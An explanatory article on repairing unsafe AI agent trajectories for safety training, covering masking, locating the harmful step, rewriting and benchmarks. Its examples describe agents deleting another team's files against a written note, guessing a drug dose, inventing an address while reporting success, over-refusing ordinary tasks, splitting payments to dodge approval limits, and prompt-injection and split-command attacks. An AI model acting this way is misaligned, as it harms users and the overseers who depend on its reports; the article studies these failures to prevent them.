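# Turning unsafe agent trajectories into safe training data

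## What is an unsafe agent trajectory, and what can be made of it?

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools. It can run commands, edit files, send email or click through web pages, and it reads what each tool returns before choosing its next action. The *trajectory* of a run is the full record of the user's instruction, the model's reasoning, its tool calls and what the tools returned. In some trajectories, the agent causes harm, such as by leaking a password or sending a payment to the wrong account. A developer who finds such a trajectory can throw it away, or edit it into an example of what the agent should have done and train a model on the result.

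Editing an unsafe trajectory is attractive because it records a situation in which a model actually went wrong, and such situations are hard to invent. Meng, Du and colleagues (2026) observe in *RSIBench-Data* that trajectories make failures easy to see but remain evidence about a model's behavior. Someone still has to turn that evidence into training material.

### One run, step by step

In an invented case, a user on a marketing team writes, "The shared drive is nearly full. Please free up 40 GB." The agent takes five steps.

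1. It lists the folders. The tool returns `cache` (45 GB of temporary files), `render-archive` (60 GB) and `projects` (80 GB).
2. It opens a text file inside `render-archive` and finds a note: "Property of the design team. Ask us before removing anything."
3. It deletes `render-archive`. The tool returns "60 GB freed."
4. It checks the free space and finds plenty.
5. It tells the user that the drive has room again.

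A *step* consists of some reasoning, an action and, usually, an observation, meaning the tool's output. Chen, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM-Based Agents with Synthetic Self-Reflected Trajectories and Partial Masking*, write a trajectory as

$$\tau = (u, t_1, a_1, o_1, \ldots, t_n, a_n, o_n)$$

where $u$ is the instruction and $t_i$, $a_i$ and $o_i$ are the thought, action and observation at step $i$. The *context* at a step is everything the agent has in view when it chooses: at step 3, the instruction, the folder list and the note. The *policy*, $\pi_\theta$, is the model seen as a rule that gives a probability to each possible next action in a given context, and $\theta$ stands for the parameters that training adjusts. Multiply the policy's probabilities over all five steps and the result is the probability that the agent behaves in exactly this way, given what the tools return.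 A *rollout* is a trajectory that comes from letting a model act in an environment, as opposed to one that somebody wrote out by hand.

An agent's context contains only part of the state of the world. *OSWorld* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes computer use as a partially observable Markov decision process, in which each action changes a hidden state and the agent sees only an observation of it, such as a screenshot. At step 3, the agent can't know whether the design team keeps a backup, because that is part of the hidden state, but the note is in its context. Step 3 is therefore the *safety-critical step*, where the agent's choice decides whether the run is safe. Steps 1 and 2 did no harm, and opening the note was good practice.

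### Harm before the answer

A chatbot produces text, which causes harm only if a user acts on it. Plaut (2026), in *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents*, points out that an agent can cause harm directly. By the time the user reads the final message in step 5, the archive is gone. A reviewer who saw only that message would find it polite and free of false statements.

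*On-Policy Self-Evolution via Failure Trajectories for Agentic Safety Alignment* (Yin, Li and Wang, 2026) starts from the observation that a harmless-looking reply can follow a tool call that has already leaked data. A refusal can also come too late, because some agents decline only after several tools have executed. *AgentHarm* (Andriushchenko, Souly and colleagues, 2024) therefore checks every message in a run for refusals.

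Plaut reproduces a real run that looks a lot like the invented one. A user asks for "a larger dosage" of the diabetes drug metformin for a patient and gives no number. The agent, a small open model called Qwen 2.5 7B, tries to update the record before reading anything. When that fails, it looks up the latest order (1,000 mg twice a day), overwrites it with a guessed dose of 1,500 mg, and reports success. After Plaut trained the same model on safety preferences, the model asked the user to confirm the new amount.

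In both cases the request was legitimate and the agent was careless. Harm can also start with a user who asks for something like a fake passport, or with a third party who plants instructions in an email or web page that the agent will read, an attack called *prompt injection*. A trajectory can also fail without causing harm. Yin and colleagues describe an agent that was asked to summarize some calendar invitations and refused the whole job after noticing a reminder that mentioned account security. A method for repairing trajectories can easily produce more of this kind of failure, called *over-refusal*.

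### Why copying the run teaches the deletion

The basic way to train on trajectories is *supervised fine-tuning* (SFT), which raises the probability of given target outputs. The training software cuts the trajectory into tokens (word fragments) $z_1, z_2, \ldots$ and minimizes a loss. Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *ROSS*, use a form that makes the moving parts easy to see; for a single trajectory it reads

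$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\frac{\sum_j m_j \log \pi_\theta(z_j \mid z_{<j})}{\sum_j m_j}$$

Here $z_{<j}$ is everything before token $j$, and the mask $m_j$ is either 1 or 0. Where $m_j = 1$, training raises the probability of token $j$ given $z_{<j}$. Where $m_j = 0$, *loss masking* removes the token from the loss but keeps it in the sequence, so the model still conditions on it when predicting later tokens.

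By convention, the loss mask is 1 for the model's reasoning, tool calls and final answers, and 0 for the user's instruction and the tool outputs. *Davinci-Tool* (2026) applies this rule to 30,395 demonstrations of tool use. The usual argument for it, given in *What Broke & Why* (2026), is that a model that learns to predict tool outputs learns to invent them, and may make up a confirmation screen instead of calling the tool and reading the real one. The loss keeps falling while this happens, so the problem doesn't show up in the training curves.

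*Don't Mask the Environment* (2026) rejects this convention and includes the observations in the loss. It argues that training on actions alone can make one particular command more likely while overwriting what the model knew about the consequences of actions. The disagreement may be smaller than it looks, because software that stops the model after each tool call prevents it from writing the tool's reply.

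The conventional loss, applied to the unedited drive run, trains the model to repeat the deletion. Suppose that at step 3 the model currently gives probability 0.2 to deleting the archive, 0.3 to clearing the cache and 0.5 to asking the user. Treated as a single unit, the delete command contributes $-\ln 0.2 \approx 1.61$ to the loss. If training raises its probability to 0.9, the contribution falls to about 0.11. The loss has no term for harm, so this counts as an improvement, even though the combined probability of asking and clearing the cache has fallen from 0.8 to 0.1. Worse, the context at step 3 includes the note, so the model learns to delete the folder after reading that it belongs to someone else.

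Keeping only successful runs does not solve the problem, because a *verifier* (a program or judge that scores a run) would pass this one if it checked only for 40 GB of free space.

Yin and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, simply to imitate failed runs. The share of attacks that succeeded on tasks with planted instructions rose from 81.2% to 83.4%, and the share of harmful requests the agent complied with rose from 71.9% to 75.0%. These increases are small, but the model already failed most of the time and had little room to get worse. A comparison model trained for longer without the failures improved slightly on both measures, so extra training does not explain the increases.

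### What masking can and cannot do

An obvious remedy is to set $m_j = 0$ on the bad step. The deletion then stays in the model's context as something that happened, but the model isn't trained to repeat it. Chen and colleagues do this with steps that a stronger "teacher" model marks as wrong. Masking made little difference to average reward across five test sets of household, shopping and science tasks (0.672 with the mask, 0.665 without), and on one household set the unmasked agent did clearly better (0.816 against 0.716). Zhang and colleagues found a larger gain when they trained on the same successful rollouts with and without a mask over mistakes and detours. The average over six benchmarks was 62.2% with the mask and 58.5% without, but these benchmarks measure competence at mathematics, coding and instruction following, so the gain is not evidence that masking makes an agent safer.

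Safety faults can also be hard to find because they may not trigger an error. *SWE-Lego* (2026), which trains agents to fix software bugs, finds bad steps by searching the terminal output for error messages, and gains over two points by masking them. *Let It Flow* (2025) likewise zeroes the loss on any turn that triggers a tool error. But deleting the archive returned "60 GB freed" and no error, so both filters would leave that step in the loss. Catching it takes a *critic*, a model or person that can say which step was wrong and why.

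Even a well-placed mask can only remove steps from training. If step 3 is masked but steps 4 and 5 are not, the model still learns to check the disk and report success after destroying another team's files, so the mask has to cover those steps too. That leaves two harmless steps and no example of what should come next. In work on text that a model should stop producing, *Context-Grounded Skill Internalization for Vision-Language Agents* (2026) directly compares masking, which stops training on a passage, with rewriting, which trains the model on a corrected version instead. Rewriting requires extra model calls.

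### Whose run, whose correction

Data is *on-policy* when the model in training produces it, and *off-policy* when it comes from another source. In a trajectory, this distinction applies separately to the situations and the outputs. If the model in training produced the five-step run, the situation at step 3 is on-policy, because this model does end up there. If a stronger model then writes a safe replacement for step 3, that output is off-policy and may use words the model in training would rarely choose.

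Suppose instead that the whole run came from a different agent. The model in training might skip the note and go straight from the folder list to the delete command. Even a perfect correction at step 3 would then train it for a situation it seldom reaches. A separate theory addresses why this mismatch can leave the model's behavior unchanged.

Published work sits at several points between these poles. Yin and colleagues stay close to on-policy. The current model produces the failures and proposes the repairs, and verifiers select which repairs to keep. Zhang and colleagues reuse rollouts from earlier versions of the same model, which they call no longer strictly on-policy. To check how far this data had drifted, they measured how much probability the current model assigned to it. On 100 mathematics problems, the old rollouts scored close to the model's own fresh ones, while an outside teacher's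 answers were much less probable. Plaut's training data is mostly off-policy. It contains trajectories from 27 models, and one of the four models Plaut trained contributed none of them.

### Five ways to convert a run

| Conversion | What stays in view | What the model trains on | In the drive example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewrite the step | Instruction, steps 1–2 | A safe action in place of step 3 | Clear `cache`, which frees 45 GB |
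| Insert a question or refusal | Instruction, steps 1–2 | A message to the user in place of step 3 | "The archive belongs to design. Shall I ask them?" |
| Append a recovery | Instruction, steps 1–3, with step 3 masked | New steps after the harm | Restore the folder from the trash and tell the user |
| Change the goal | The recorded actions | The same actions under a new instruction or label | File the run under "Design has approved deleting its archive; please do it" |
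| Pair with a correction | Instruction, steps 1–2 | A preference for the safe step 3 over the recorded one | Clearing `cache` beats deleting `render-archive` |

The first row is a *safe continuation*, in which the agent finishes the legitimate task and avoids the hazard. It works here only because the drive holds 45 GB of temporary files. Without those files, asking would be the better correction.

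Any edit at step 3 also makes the old steps 4 and 5 false, since the drive would no longer look as they describe. Someone has to cut or replace them. Where the benchmark allows it, Yin and colleagues reset the environment to its starting state and execute each proposed repair from there.

The mask matters in the recovery row. The *Xiaomi-GUI-0 Technical Report* (2026), on an agent that operates phone screens, describes archived runs that contain the student model's error, a teacher's judgment of it and the teacher's recovery, so the student sees both what an error looks like and how to recover from one. Training on such data without a mask is risky. *FaithEyes* (2026) masks the earlier, mistaken call in its two-call runs because the model may otherwise learn to make the mistake on purpose and then fix it. That habit would be harmful in an agent with delete permissions.

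The last row is used for a different kind of training, *direct preference optimization* (DPO), which raises the probability of a preferred output relative to a rejected one. The unsafe step is the rejected output.

### How experiments keep score

Four test suites recur in this research, and they differ mainly in where the danger comes from.

ToolEmu covers careless agents. Most of its 144 tasks are legitimate requests with a hidden risk. In one, which is close to the running example, the user's disk is almost full and some files need to be deleted. One language model simulates the tools, and another grades the finished run from 0 to 3 for safety and, separately, for helpfulness. According to Plaut, a run that does the job unsafely typically gets 0 or 1 for safety and 3 for helpfulness, while total refusal gets 3 for safety and 0 for helpfulness. An agent that spots the gap in the request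 and offers the user clear options typically gets 3 for safety and 2 for helpfulness, and one that gathers information before acting safely gets 3 on both. Plaut removed the safety wording from the original instructions for grading helpfulness to keep the two scores separate, so these helpfulness scores aren't directly comparable with those from the unmodified test.

*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) covers prompt injection. It combines 97 ordinary tasks in email, team chat, travel booking and banking with attackers' goals to make 629 security cases, though *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) puts the number of combinations at over 900. Code checks the final state of the environment to see, for example, whether money was transferred. Debenedetti and colleagues avoided a language-model judge because an injection that fools the agent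 might also fool the judge.

*Attack success rate* is the share of cases in which the attacker achieves their goal. *Task success rate* is the share of tasks the agent completes, which under attack means the user's original tasks. Either number can be misleading on its own, because an agent that refuses everything has a perfect attack success rate of zero but completes no tasks.

AgentHarm covers malicious users, with 110 harmful tasks (440 counting variants) in 11 categories such as fraud and harassment. Each task requires two to eight tools. Most of the grading uses fixed checks on what the agent did. Every task also has a harmless counterpart, which shows whether a low harm score reflects good judgment or incompetence.

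OSWorld measures an agent's ability on 369 tasks in a real operating system, each with a script that checks the result. Safety researchers can use a test like this to see whether a safer agent can still do its work. OSWorld runs in virtual machines that restore from a snapshot, so an agent that deletes the wrong folder does no lasting damage.

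## How is the step that caused the harm found?

The step where a correction is inserted affects what the model learns. In the drive run, a correction at step 4, where the agent checks the free space, is too late because the design team's archive is already gone. A correction at step 2, where the agent opens the note, teaches the model to hesitate before reading a file, even though reading the note was the only thing that could have saved the archive.

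*StepSafe* (2026), which trains a monitor to interrupt agents in time, marks three points in each unsafe run: the first observable signal of danger, a boundary, and the last action at which harm can still be prevented. The monitor should let the agent continue before the signal, ask between the signal and the boundary, and stop the agent at or after the boundary. It earns no credit after the third point. In the drive run, all three points fall on step 3, because only the agent's actions count and the warning first appears in a tool output. The points could fall on different steps if the agent moved the archive to the trash at one step and emptied the trash at the next.

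*DreamGuard* (2026) looks for the earliest proposed action whose execution would cause a concrete hazard. An action that only looks sensitive doesn't count. When the record doesn't support a reliable choice, the paper keeps the run's "unsafe" label but excludes the run from its timing measurements. The same caution makes sense for training data, since a correction at a guessed step can easily teach the wrong lesson.

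### Programs, end states and declared effects

The most dependable evidence comes from a program that checks every step. SCOPE, a method covered later, uses per-step hazard detectors. In the drive run, a rule that rejects any delete command aimed at another team's folder would flag step 3 every time. But someone has to write that rule in advance, and here the ownership information is in a text file that a simple permission check would not read.

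Checks on the final state are often easier to write, because one condition covers every route the agent might take. τ-bench, a customer-service test used in *Counsel* (Pisupati, Broomfield and colleagues, 2026), compares the database at the end of a conversation with a known correct version. A mismatch shows that the run failed, but not which step caused the failure. The comparison can also miss harm that the agent later undid. If an agent copies a customer list into a public folder and deletes the copy ten steps later, the final state is correct, even though anyone could have downloaded the list in between.

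Running the same check after every step addresses both problems. Let $s_t$ be the state of the environment after step $t$, and let $V(s_t) = 0$ mean that the state violates the rule. The first violating step is then

$$t^* = \min\{t : V(s_t) = 0\}$$

This requires an environment that can return to an earlier state. Yin and colleagues already reset theirs to score proposed repairs, and EffectWorld's replay verifier and SafeBranch's rollback, both covered later, also revisit recorded runs. A binary search over the steps would be faster, but it works only if a violation persists once it has occurred. It would fail in the customer list example because the copy was deleted.

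A tool's declared effects, such as deleting data or sending messages outside the company, are a weaker clue. They narrow the search. In the drive run, for example, only step 3 calls a tool that changes anything. But they can't establish which step is to blame, because clearing the cache would use the same delete tool. *StepGuard* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to screen actions and includes harmless runs in the training data that use the same tools as the unsafe ones, so that the model does not treat the tool itself as a sign of danger.

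Declarations can also be false. *ATBench* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can diagnose 1,000 synthetic runs, some of which contain tools with undisclosed malicious behavior. The best of four models compared identified such a tool as the source of the risk in 24% of cases, and the other three almost never did.

### From the outcome back to the choice

Some violations are visible before the action runs. At step 3 of the drive run, the context contains both the proposed command and the note that forbids it, so a critic can judge the command without seeing what happens next. Other violations show only in the outcome, and someone has to trace the outcome back to the step that caused it.

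In an example from *HINTBench* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026), an agent looks up three hotel addresses, and one lookup fails. The agent invents the missing address and tells the user that it found all three. Suppose we extend the example so that the agent later books a taxi to the invented address. The booking is the step that costs money and strands the user, but it follows sensibly from the false address. Correcting only the booking would leave the invention in place as acceptable behavior.

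A workable rule is to choose the earliest step where a different choice would have avoided the harm and the context contained a reason to make that choice. The step where the agent invented an address qualifies, because the context showed that the lookup had failed. Requiring a reason in the context guards against *hindsight leakage*, a correction that relies on facts the agent could not have known at that step. If the lookup had returned a wrong address with no sign of trouble, the agent would have made no mistake by using it, and training it to distrust that result would teach it nothing useful.

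Models are worse at telling unsafe runs from safe ones when they can't see how the run ends. Wang, Hou and colleagues study runs in which nobody attacks the agent and the tools return truthful results. With complete runs, the best model reached 80.3 on F1, a score out of 100 that penalizes both misses and false alarms (here averaged over the safe and unsafe classes). When they cut each unsafe run just after its first risky action and mixed in openings from safe runs, the best score fell to 64.4, and most models leaned toward answering "safe". The models seem to have relied partly on seeing the consequences.

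A critic's accuracy also varies with the kind of action it judges. Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-5.4 judged proposed actions correctly 93.9% of the time on one test set and 68.8% on another. A critic's accuracy on one family of hazards is therefore a poor guide to its accuracy on another.

### How well models diagnose a run

The ATBench results show that a correct verdict can come with an explanation that is far from useful. Each unsafe run has three labels: the source of the risk, how the agent failed (one of 14 failure modes) and the resulting harm. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, and every column except the first covers only unsafe runs.

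| Model | Safe or unsafe | Risk source | Failure mode | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 73.7 | 33.6 | 13.5 | 30.2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 76.4 | 18.4 | 8.3 | 15.0 |
| Qwen3-8B after training on repaired failures | 77.8 | 49.2 | 18.4 | 43.1 |
| AgentDoG 1.5, 4B | 72.4 | 75.2 | 27.5 | 62.9 |
| AgentDoG 1.5, 4B unified | 78.4 | 24.1 | 9.5 | 28.4 |

Li and colleagues report the first two rows. Yin and colleagues reproduce them and add the third, their own model. The last two come from *AgentDoG 1.5* (2026), which trains small models to diagnose agent runs. The unified version gives the best verdicts in the table and some of the worst diagnoses, though its developers did not tune it for diagnosis. A developer who picked a critic by its verdicts alone could end up with one that is poor at identifying what went wrong.

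Guessing evenly among the 14 failure-mode categories would score about 7%, so 13.5% is poor, but human annotators agreed with one another on the failure mode only 67.3% of the time, and some of the categories are similar. For instance, when an agent chose a malicious tool, models tended to describe the failure as an action without proper confirmation. AgentDoG 1.5 has an advantage because its training data comes from an extended version of the pipeline that produced ATBench.

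When runs will be edited, false alarms matter as much as misses. GPT-5.4 caught 87.1% of the unsafe runs, but the published figures imply that it also flagged about 199 of the 503 safe ones. Editing those safe runs would replace acceptable behavior with needless caution.

None of these labels gives a step number. Wang, Hou and colleagues do ask for one, in runs that average 24 steps, but they count an answer as correct if it is within three steps of the right one. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had an F1 score of 58.2 for locating the error, and 36.1 when it also had to name the type of error from a list of twelve. Trained people scored 89.6 and 73.2. A three-step tolerance is far too loose for editing, because a correction three steps late can come after the deletion it was meant to prevent. Newer models may do better, but they would have to improve a lot to place edits without supervision.

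Pisupati and colleagues asked human annotators to check 1,131 critiques in which a model had flagged a single step in a customer-service or coding run. The annotators judged 555 of them fully correct. Another 289 flagged the right step but gave a poor reason, and 287 flagged a step that was fine. In one of these 287, the judge objected prematurely to a coding agent's reasonable intermediate step, the same kind of mistake as blaming the drive agent for opening the note. Judges made fewer mistakes with extra reasoning. One judge model, GPT-OSS-120B, flagged wrongly in 41% of its critiques at a low reasoning setting and in 16% at a high one.

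The strongest judge matched the annotators on about 88% of error locations and 65% of explanations. These figures are much higher than the HINTBench scores, but the two tests measure different things. The annotators reviewed only steps that a judge had flagged, so errors that every judge missed do not lower any judge's score. The judges also looked for errors of any kind, including inefficiency, and many of those are unrelated to safety.

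Judges often err even when they only have to pick the better of two runs of the same task, rather than find the fault in one. On Plan-RewardBench, a benchmark introduced in *Aligning Agents via Planning* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026), the best judge chose correctly 70.0% of the time on average, where guessing would give 50%. On safety, general-purpose language models ranged from 40.7% to 84.8%, though with only 51 pairs the exact ranking means little. Accuracy fell sharply in comparisons longer than 32,000 tokens. The judges also tended to give too little weight to a violation at the end of a run if many harmless turns came before it. This bias is a problem here because an agent often does preparatory work before it does any damage.

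A critic that can't tell where to edit a run may still be useful as a filter. *AgentDoG 1.5* screened 32,787 synthetic pairs of runs and kept the 28,705 whose safe version handled the danger properly. A small model trained on the filtered set, together with ordinary tool-use data, scored 20.3% for harm on AgentHarm, compared with 31.9% with the unfiltered set. But filtering did not prevent a loss of usefulness. On AgentDyn, a prompt-injection test, both trained models completed only 6.1% of ordinary tasks, down from 49.4% before training.

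### What human annotators add

Researchers measure model critics against people, but people are slow and don't always agree. Pisupati and colleagues' annotators took about 20 minutes to check the flagged steps in each customer-service run and 30 minutes in each coding run. Like model critics, people find it easier to recognize a bad run than to explain it. When reviewers audited all of ATBench, they changed the safe-or-unsafe verdict on only five runs but corrected the detailed labels on about a quarter of the unsafe runs (129).

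Splitting the work between a model and human reviewers is a reasonable compromise. For *DreamGuard*, GPT-5.1 proposed a first hazard step wherever the source data had no reliable label, two people independently reviewed each proposal, and a further round settled their disagreements. *StepSafe* relies on a model, GPT-5.6 Luna, to place its landmarks. The model is given the complete run and its published verdict, which makes the task easier, but its placements are still judgments that could be wrong.

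### When no single step is to blame

So far the search has assumed that one step caused the harm. Some datasets are built so that this is true. Zheng and colleagues discard any planned scenario without a unique unsafe action. According to *DriftNet* (2026), the TraceSafe dataset inserts a risk into exactly one step of each run. In HINTBench, by contrast, the 430 risky runs contain 978 risky steps, an average of more than two per run.

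Calls that are harmful only in combination are harder to handle than several errors in one run. In an invented example, a company lets its agent make payments of up to $1,000 each without approval, with a total limit of $5,000 a day. The agent settles a $9,000 invoice with ten payments of $900. A program that checks each payment against the $1,000 limit passes all ten, but one that keeps a running total stops at the sixth, which brings the sum to $5,400.

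The sixth payment is identical to the first, so the action alone doesn't show why it is wrong. A correction there has to teach the model to add up its earlier payments. It also has to remove payments seven to ten, since skipping only the sixth would let the seventh cross the limit. If the agent's reasoning before the first payment was "split the invoice to avoid asking for approval", the correction belongs at that thought.

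An attacker can exploit the same gap. *Reassembling Distributed Risk* (Dai, Ji and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to write one small function that returns part of a destructive command, then a second that returns the rest, and finally asks it to run the two together. The last request mentions only the functions. It is easy to blame the step that runs the command, but the evidence against that step is in earlier turns, so a critic that sees one step at a time will miss it.

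Dai and colleagues obtain a safe target by restating the whole task openly to the same model and recording what it does. They then train a small add-on to make the model behave the same safe way in the original, disguised conversation, discarding conversations in which the harm happened before the final turn. Attack success fell below 8%, compared with roughly 20% to 34% for the strongest competing defense. Every training example starts from the final turn, so nobody has to search for the step that caused the harm. This suits attacks designed to finish on that turn. In use, the add-on processes the whole conversation again before each action, so in principle it could stop the split invoice partway through.

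Labels can also show degrees of danger. *Agent MechSuits* (2026) points out that marking every step of a malicious run as harmful mislabels innocent actions, while marking the preparation as harmless understates the risk. It marks only the steps that carry out the attack as harmful, and separately tests whether a detector can predict later harmful steps. *JANUS* (2026) labels the run so far at each key decision point as safe, potentially unsafe or unsafe. Of its 75,180 training examples, 22,415 are labeled potentially unsafe. The first few payments in the split invoice example might belong in that category, because a second $900 payment to the same supplier is not a violation but is a good reason to check what the first one was for.

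## How is a bad step critiqued and rewritten?

Once a developer knows which step went wrong, a person or a model has to write a better one. The usual method comes from chatbot training. In *Constitutional AI* (2022), researchers at Anthropic took a model that followed even harmful instructions and had it repair its own replies. For example, after the model explained how to break into a neighbor's wifi, they used pre-written instructions to have it critique that reply and then revise it in light of the critique. The revised reply described the hacking as an invasion of privacy and advised against it. The researchers could repeat the cycle, basing the instructions on a randomly chosen principle each time. They then trained a model on the original question paired with the final revision, without the critique. They also tried having the model revise its replies without writing a critique first,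 but kept the critique in their main experiments.

Correcting one step in an agent's run makes the later steps invalid, so the procedure has to replace them too. The researchers could replace a chatbot's reply without changing anything else because the reply ends the exchange.

### The procedure

Let $h_k$ be the context at step $k$. If step $k$ is the bad one, the full procedure runs as follows.

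1. Cut the run just before step $k$ and keep $h_k$. In the drive run, $k = 3$, so $h_3$ ends with the design team's note.
2. Ask a critic what was wrong with the recorded thought $t_k$ and action $a_k$. A good critique $c$ would be: "The note says the archive belongs to the design team, who want to be asked first. `cache` holds 45 GB of temporary files, which is enough."
3. Give a rewriter the context, the bad step and the critique, and ask for a new thought $t'_k$ and action $a'_k$. The new thought might be: "The archive belongs to design, so I'll leave it alone. Clearing `cache` frees more than the 40 GB the user needs." The new action clears `cache`.
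4. Restore the environment to its state after step $k-1$, execute $a'_k$, and let an agent carry on to the end. The archive is back, the tool returns "45 GB freed", and the agent tells the user what it removed.
5. Run a verifier on the result. Here it should check that the archive still exists and that at least 40 GB is free. If either check fails, return to step 2 or discard the run.
6. Delete the bad step, its old continuation and the critique.
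7. Train on what remains, with the loss mask at 1 for the new thought, the new action and the agent's later steps.

The cut needs a separate check because a correction is pointless if $h_k$ already contains the harm. Dai and colleagues checked 78 saved openings for this and discarded two. A safe way to do the task must also exist at that step, a condition that *SafeBranch* (2026) includes in its definition of a safety-critical step.

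Step 6 matters because of what the model will have in view when it works alone. Training should raise

$$\log \pi_\theta(t'_k, a'_k \mid h_k) \quad\text{rather than}\quad \log \pi_\theta(t'_k, a'_k \mid h_k, t_k, a_k, c)$$

The expression on the right trains the model to behave well after a critic has told it what it did wrong, but there is no critic in deployment. The new thought also shouldn't contain phrases like "as the reviewer noted", because they would train the agent to mention a reviewer who isn't there.

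*SafeAgent* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a shorter version of this procedure, which an earlier version of the paper (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) called AutoSafe. In AutoSafe, an evaluator model judges each action before a simulator executes it. The run stops at the first unsafe action. A second model then writes a reflection on the mistake, and the agent tries again until the evaluator accepts an action or the retries run out. The training example pairs the opening of the run with the accepted action and leaves out the reflection.

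AutoSafe thus replaces steps 4 and 5 with a judgment of a single action. This is cheap (generating a risky scenario costs about 10 cents and takes a minute), and no observation can be out of date because nothing comes after the correction. However, the agent gets no example of how to finish the task. On the drive run, it would learn to clear `cache` but not what to do if that freed less space than expected.

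### Editing the thought, the action or both

The crudest option is to edit only the action and leave the thought unchanged. The record would then contain the thought "The archive is the biggest folder, so I'll delete it", followed by a command that clears `cache`. A model trained on such examples learns that its actions need not follow from its reasoning.

The opposite choice is to edit only the thought and let the agent work out a new action from it. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Think Twice Before You Act*, do this with a small model called Thought-Aligner, which runs beside the agent. After the agent writes a thought, and before any tool runs, Thought-Aligner replaces the thought:

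$$t'_k = g_\phi(u, \text{earlier thoughts and observations}, t_k), \qquad a'_k \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid h_k, t'_k)$$

Only $\phi$, the corrector's parameters, changes in training. The agent's own parameters $\theta$ stay as they were.

To build the training data, four large models generated over 20,000 instructions, acted them out, labeled each thought as safe or unsafe, and drafted corrections. Human annotators then found the earliest unsafe thought in each run and edited it as little as possible. This produced about 41,000 unsafe thoughts with corrections and 33,000 safe thoughts. Training starts with the safe thoughts, which the corrector learns to copy unchanged so that it doesn't rewrite every thought.

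The weakness of this approach is that the agent may not act on its corrected thought. *SEAM* (2026) tests agents that operate a computer through its screens, with tasks such as confirming an MRI scan for a patient who has a pacemaker. In 81–87% of harmful runs with DeepSeek-1017 and 50% with GLM-5.3-Flash, the agent wrote down the conflict and confirmed the action anyway. However, the agents often wrote something closer to a worry ("Hmm. This is a potential safety issue") than to a decision. A corrected thought can improve on this by ending with what the agent will do next.

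Training the agent itself usually means editing both the thought and the action and checking that they match. An experiment by Anthropic addresses whether the rewritten thought adds anything beyond the right action.

### Re-running what follows, or inventing it

Executing the corrected action can produce unexpected results. Suppose the tool returns "31 GB freed; 14 GB in use by a running program." The agent is 9 GB short and has to look elsewhere or tell the user. A model that had written the rest of the run without executing it would probably have filled in "45 GB freed" and moved on, and the training data would have missed this useful case. But not every environment can return to an earlier state, and collecting the original failure on a real computer can cause damage.

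A rewrite can sometimes keep the steps that followed the bad one. *EMBGuard* (2026), on robots and other embodied agents, marks one risky step in each run, inserts steps that remove the hazard, and then resumes the original actions. This works when the rest of the task doesn't depend on how the agent handled the hazard. For example, a robot that moves a cloth away from a stove can still cook the same meal. The later steps of the drive run can't be kept, because they report on the deletion itself.

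A third option is to have a language model simulate the environment. Wang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs as Scalable, General-Purpose Simulators For Evolving Digital Agent Training*, prompt a model to summarize the next screen, draft its contents and convert the draft into a structured page, while fixed rules handle simple actions like scrolling. Agents trained on these simulated screens did better than agents trained with the same pipeline on the real test environments. That result is for ordinary web and phone tasks, where variety matters a lot. Safety data relies more on consistency, because whether a command is safe may depend on a file the agent read several steps earlier.

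Language models that simulate computers tend to lose track of files. In *MirrorGuard*, Zhang, Dai and colleagues (2026) therefore keep an explicit record of every window and file. A language model decides how each action changes the record, and ordinary code turns the record into the text that the agent reads, so a deleted file stays deleted. To test the simulator, they compared a corrector trained on its runs with one trained on runs that a language model had written directly from task descriptions. Across three kinds of risk, an agent based on Qwen2.5-VL-72B behaved unsafely in 15.7% of cases with the first corrector and 83.3% with the second. On the hardest tasks, which involved pushing code to GitHub without leaking private files, the rates were 41.2% and 100%. The record-keeping may not explain the whole difference, because the simulator also makes an agent act one step at a time, while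 the other method writes each run in one go.

### Who should write the correction?

A stronger model isn't necessarily a better corrector. Jiang and colleagues took the four large models that had drafted their training data and used them, without further training, to correct the thoughts of a Llama-3.3-70B agent. The agent was safe in 49.3% to 72.9% of ToolEmu cases with these models, and in 93.1% with the trained 7B corrector. The 7B corrector took about a tenth of a second per correction, compared with 12 seconds for the slowest large model. The human edits probably account for part of the difference in safety, but the experiment doesn't separate their effect from that of training.

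Which model generates the data matters less than one might expect in AutoSafe too. A Llama model with 8 billion parameters was safe in 62% of test scenarios when trained on data from GPT-4o, and in 76% when trained on data from the open model Qwen-72B.

An agent can also write its own corrections, as in Yin and colleagues' work, so that the wording stays close to what it would naturally produce. Dai and colleagues sample eight candidate answers per task from the model they want to protect. But agents are unreliable judges of their own plans. When Zhou and colleagues asked GPT-4o to reflect on each action before taking it, its safety score on 50 ToolEmu scenarios fell from 34.7% to 26.0%. Self-correction is less risky when producing training data, because a separate evaluator can reject a bad attempt before anyone trains on it.

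### Corrections that know too much

A critic that has read the whole run has information the agent lacked. Suppose the drive record continues with a message in which the head of design says the archive held the only copy of the autumn campaign. A rewriter with the full record might produce this thought for step 3: "The archive holds the only copy of the autumn campaign, so I'll clear `cache` instead." The action is right and a verifier would pass it, but nothing in $h_3$ mentions a campaign. This is hindsight leakage, and training on it teaches the agent to state facts it hasn't looked up.

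A leak can also hide in the action, where it is harder to spot. Imagine a drive with two old folders of 45 GB each and no notes. The agent deletes one, which turns out to have held the only copy of something valuable. A rewriter that knows this has the agent delete the other folder. Write $f$ for the fact that came out later and $R(a \mid h, f)$ for the probability that the rewriter picks action $a$. The model in training never has $f$ in its context, so the policy with the lowest average loss is

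$$\pi^*(a \mid h) = \sum_f P(f \mid h)\, R(a \mid h, f)$$

If each folder is the valuable one in half of such cases, this policy deletes each with probability ½. The trained agent therefore destroys the only copy half the time, even though every training example is safe. A correction based on the context alone would have had the agent open both folders first or ask the user.

The simplest filter is to hide what happened after the bad step from every person or model that writes the correction. AutoSafe comes close because it stops before the unsafe action executes, so there is no outcome to reveal. Its evaluator does receive a smaller hint, the category of harm that the scenario was designed to produce, such as data loss. Thought-Aligner's pipeline reveals more. As Jiang and colleagues define it, the models that label a thought and draft its correction receive the history, including the tool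 output that followed the thought, whereas the trained corrector gets only what came before. Human reviewers have to catch any later information that gets into a correction this way.

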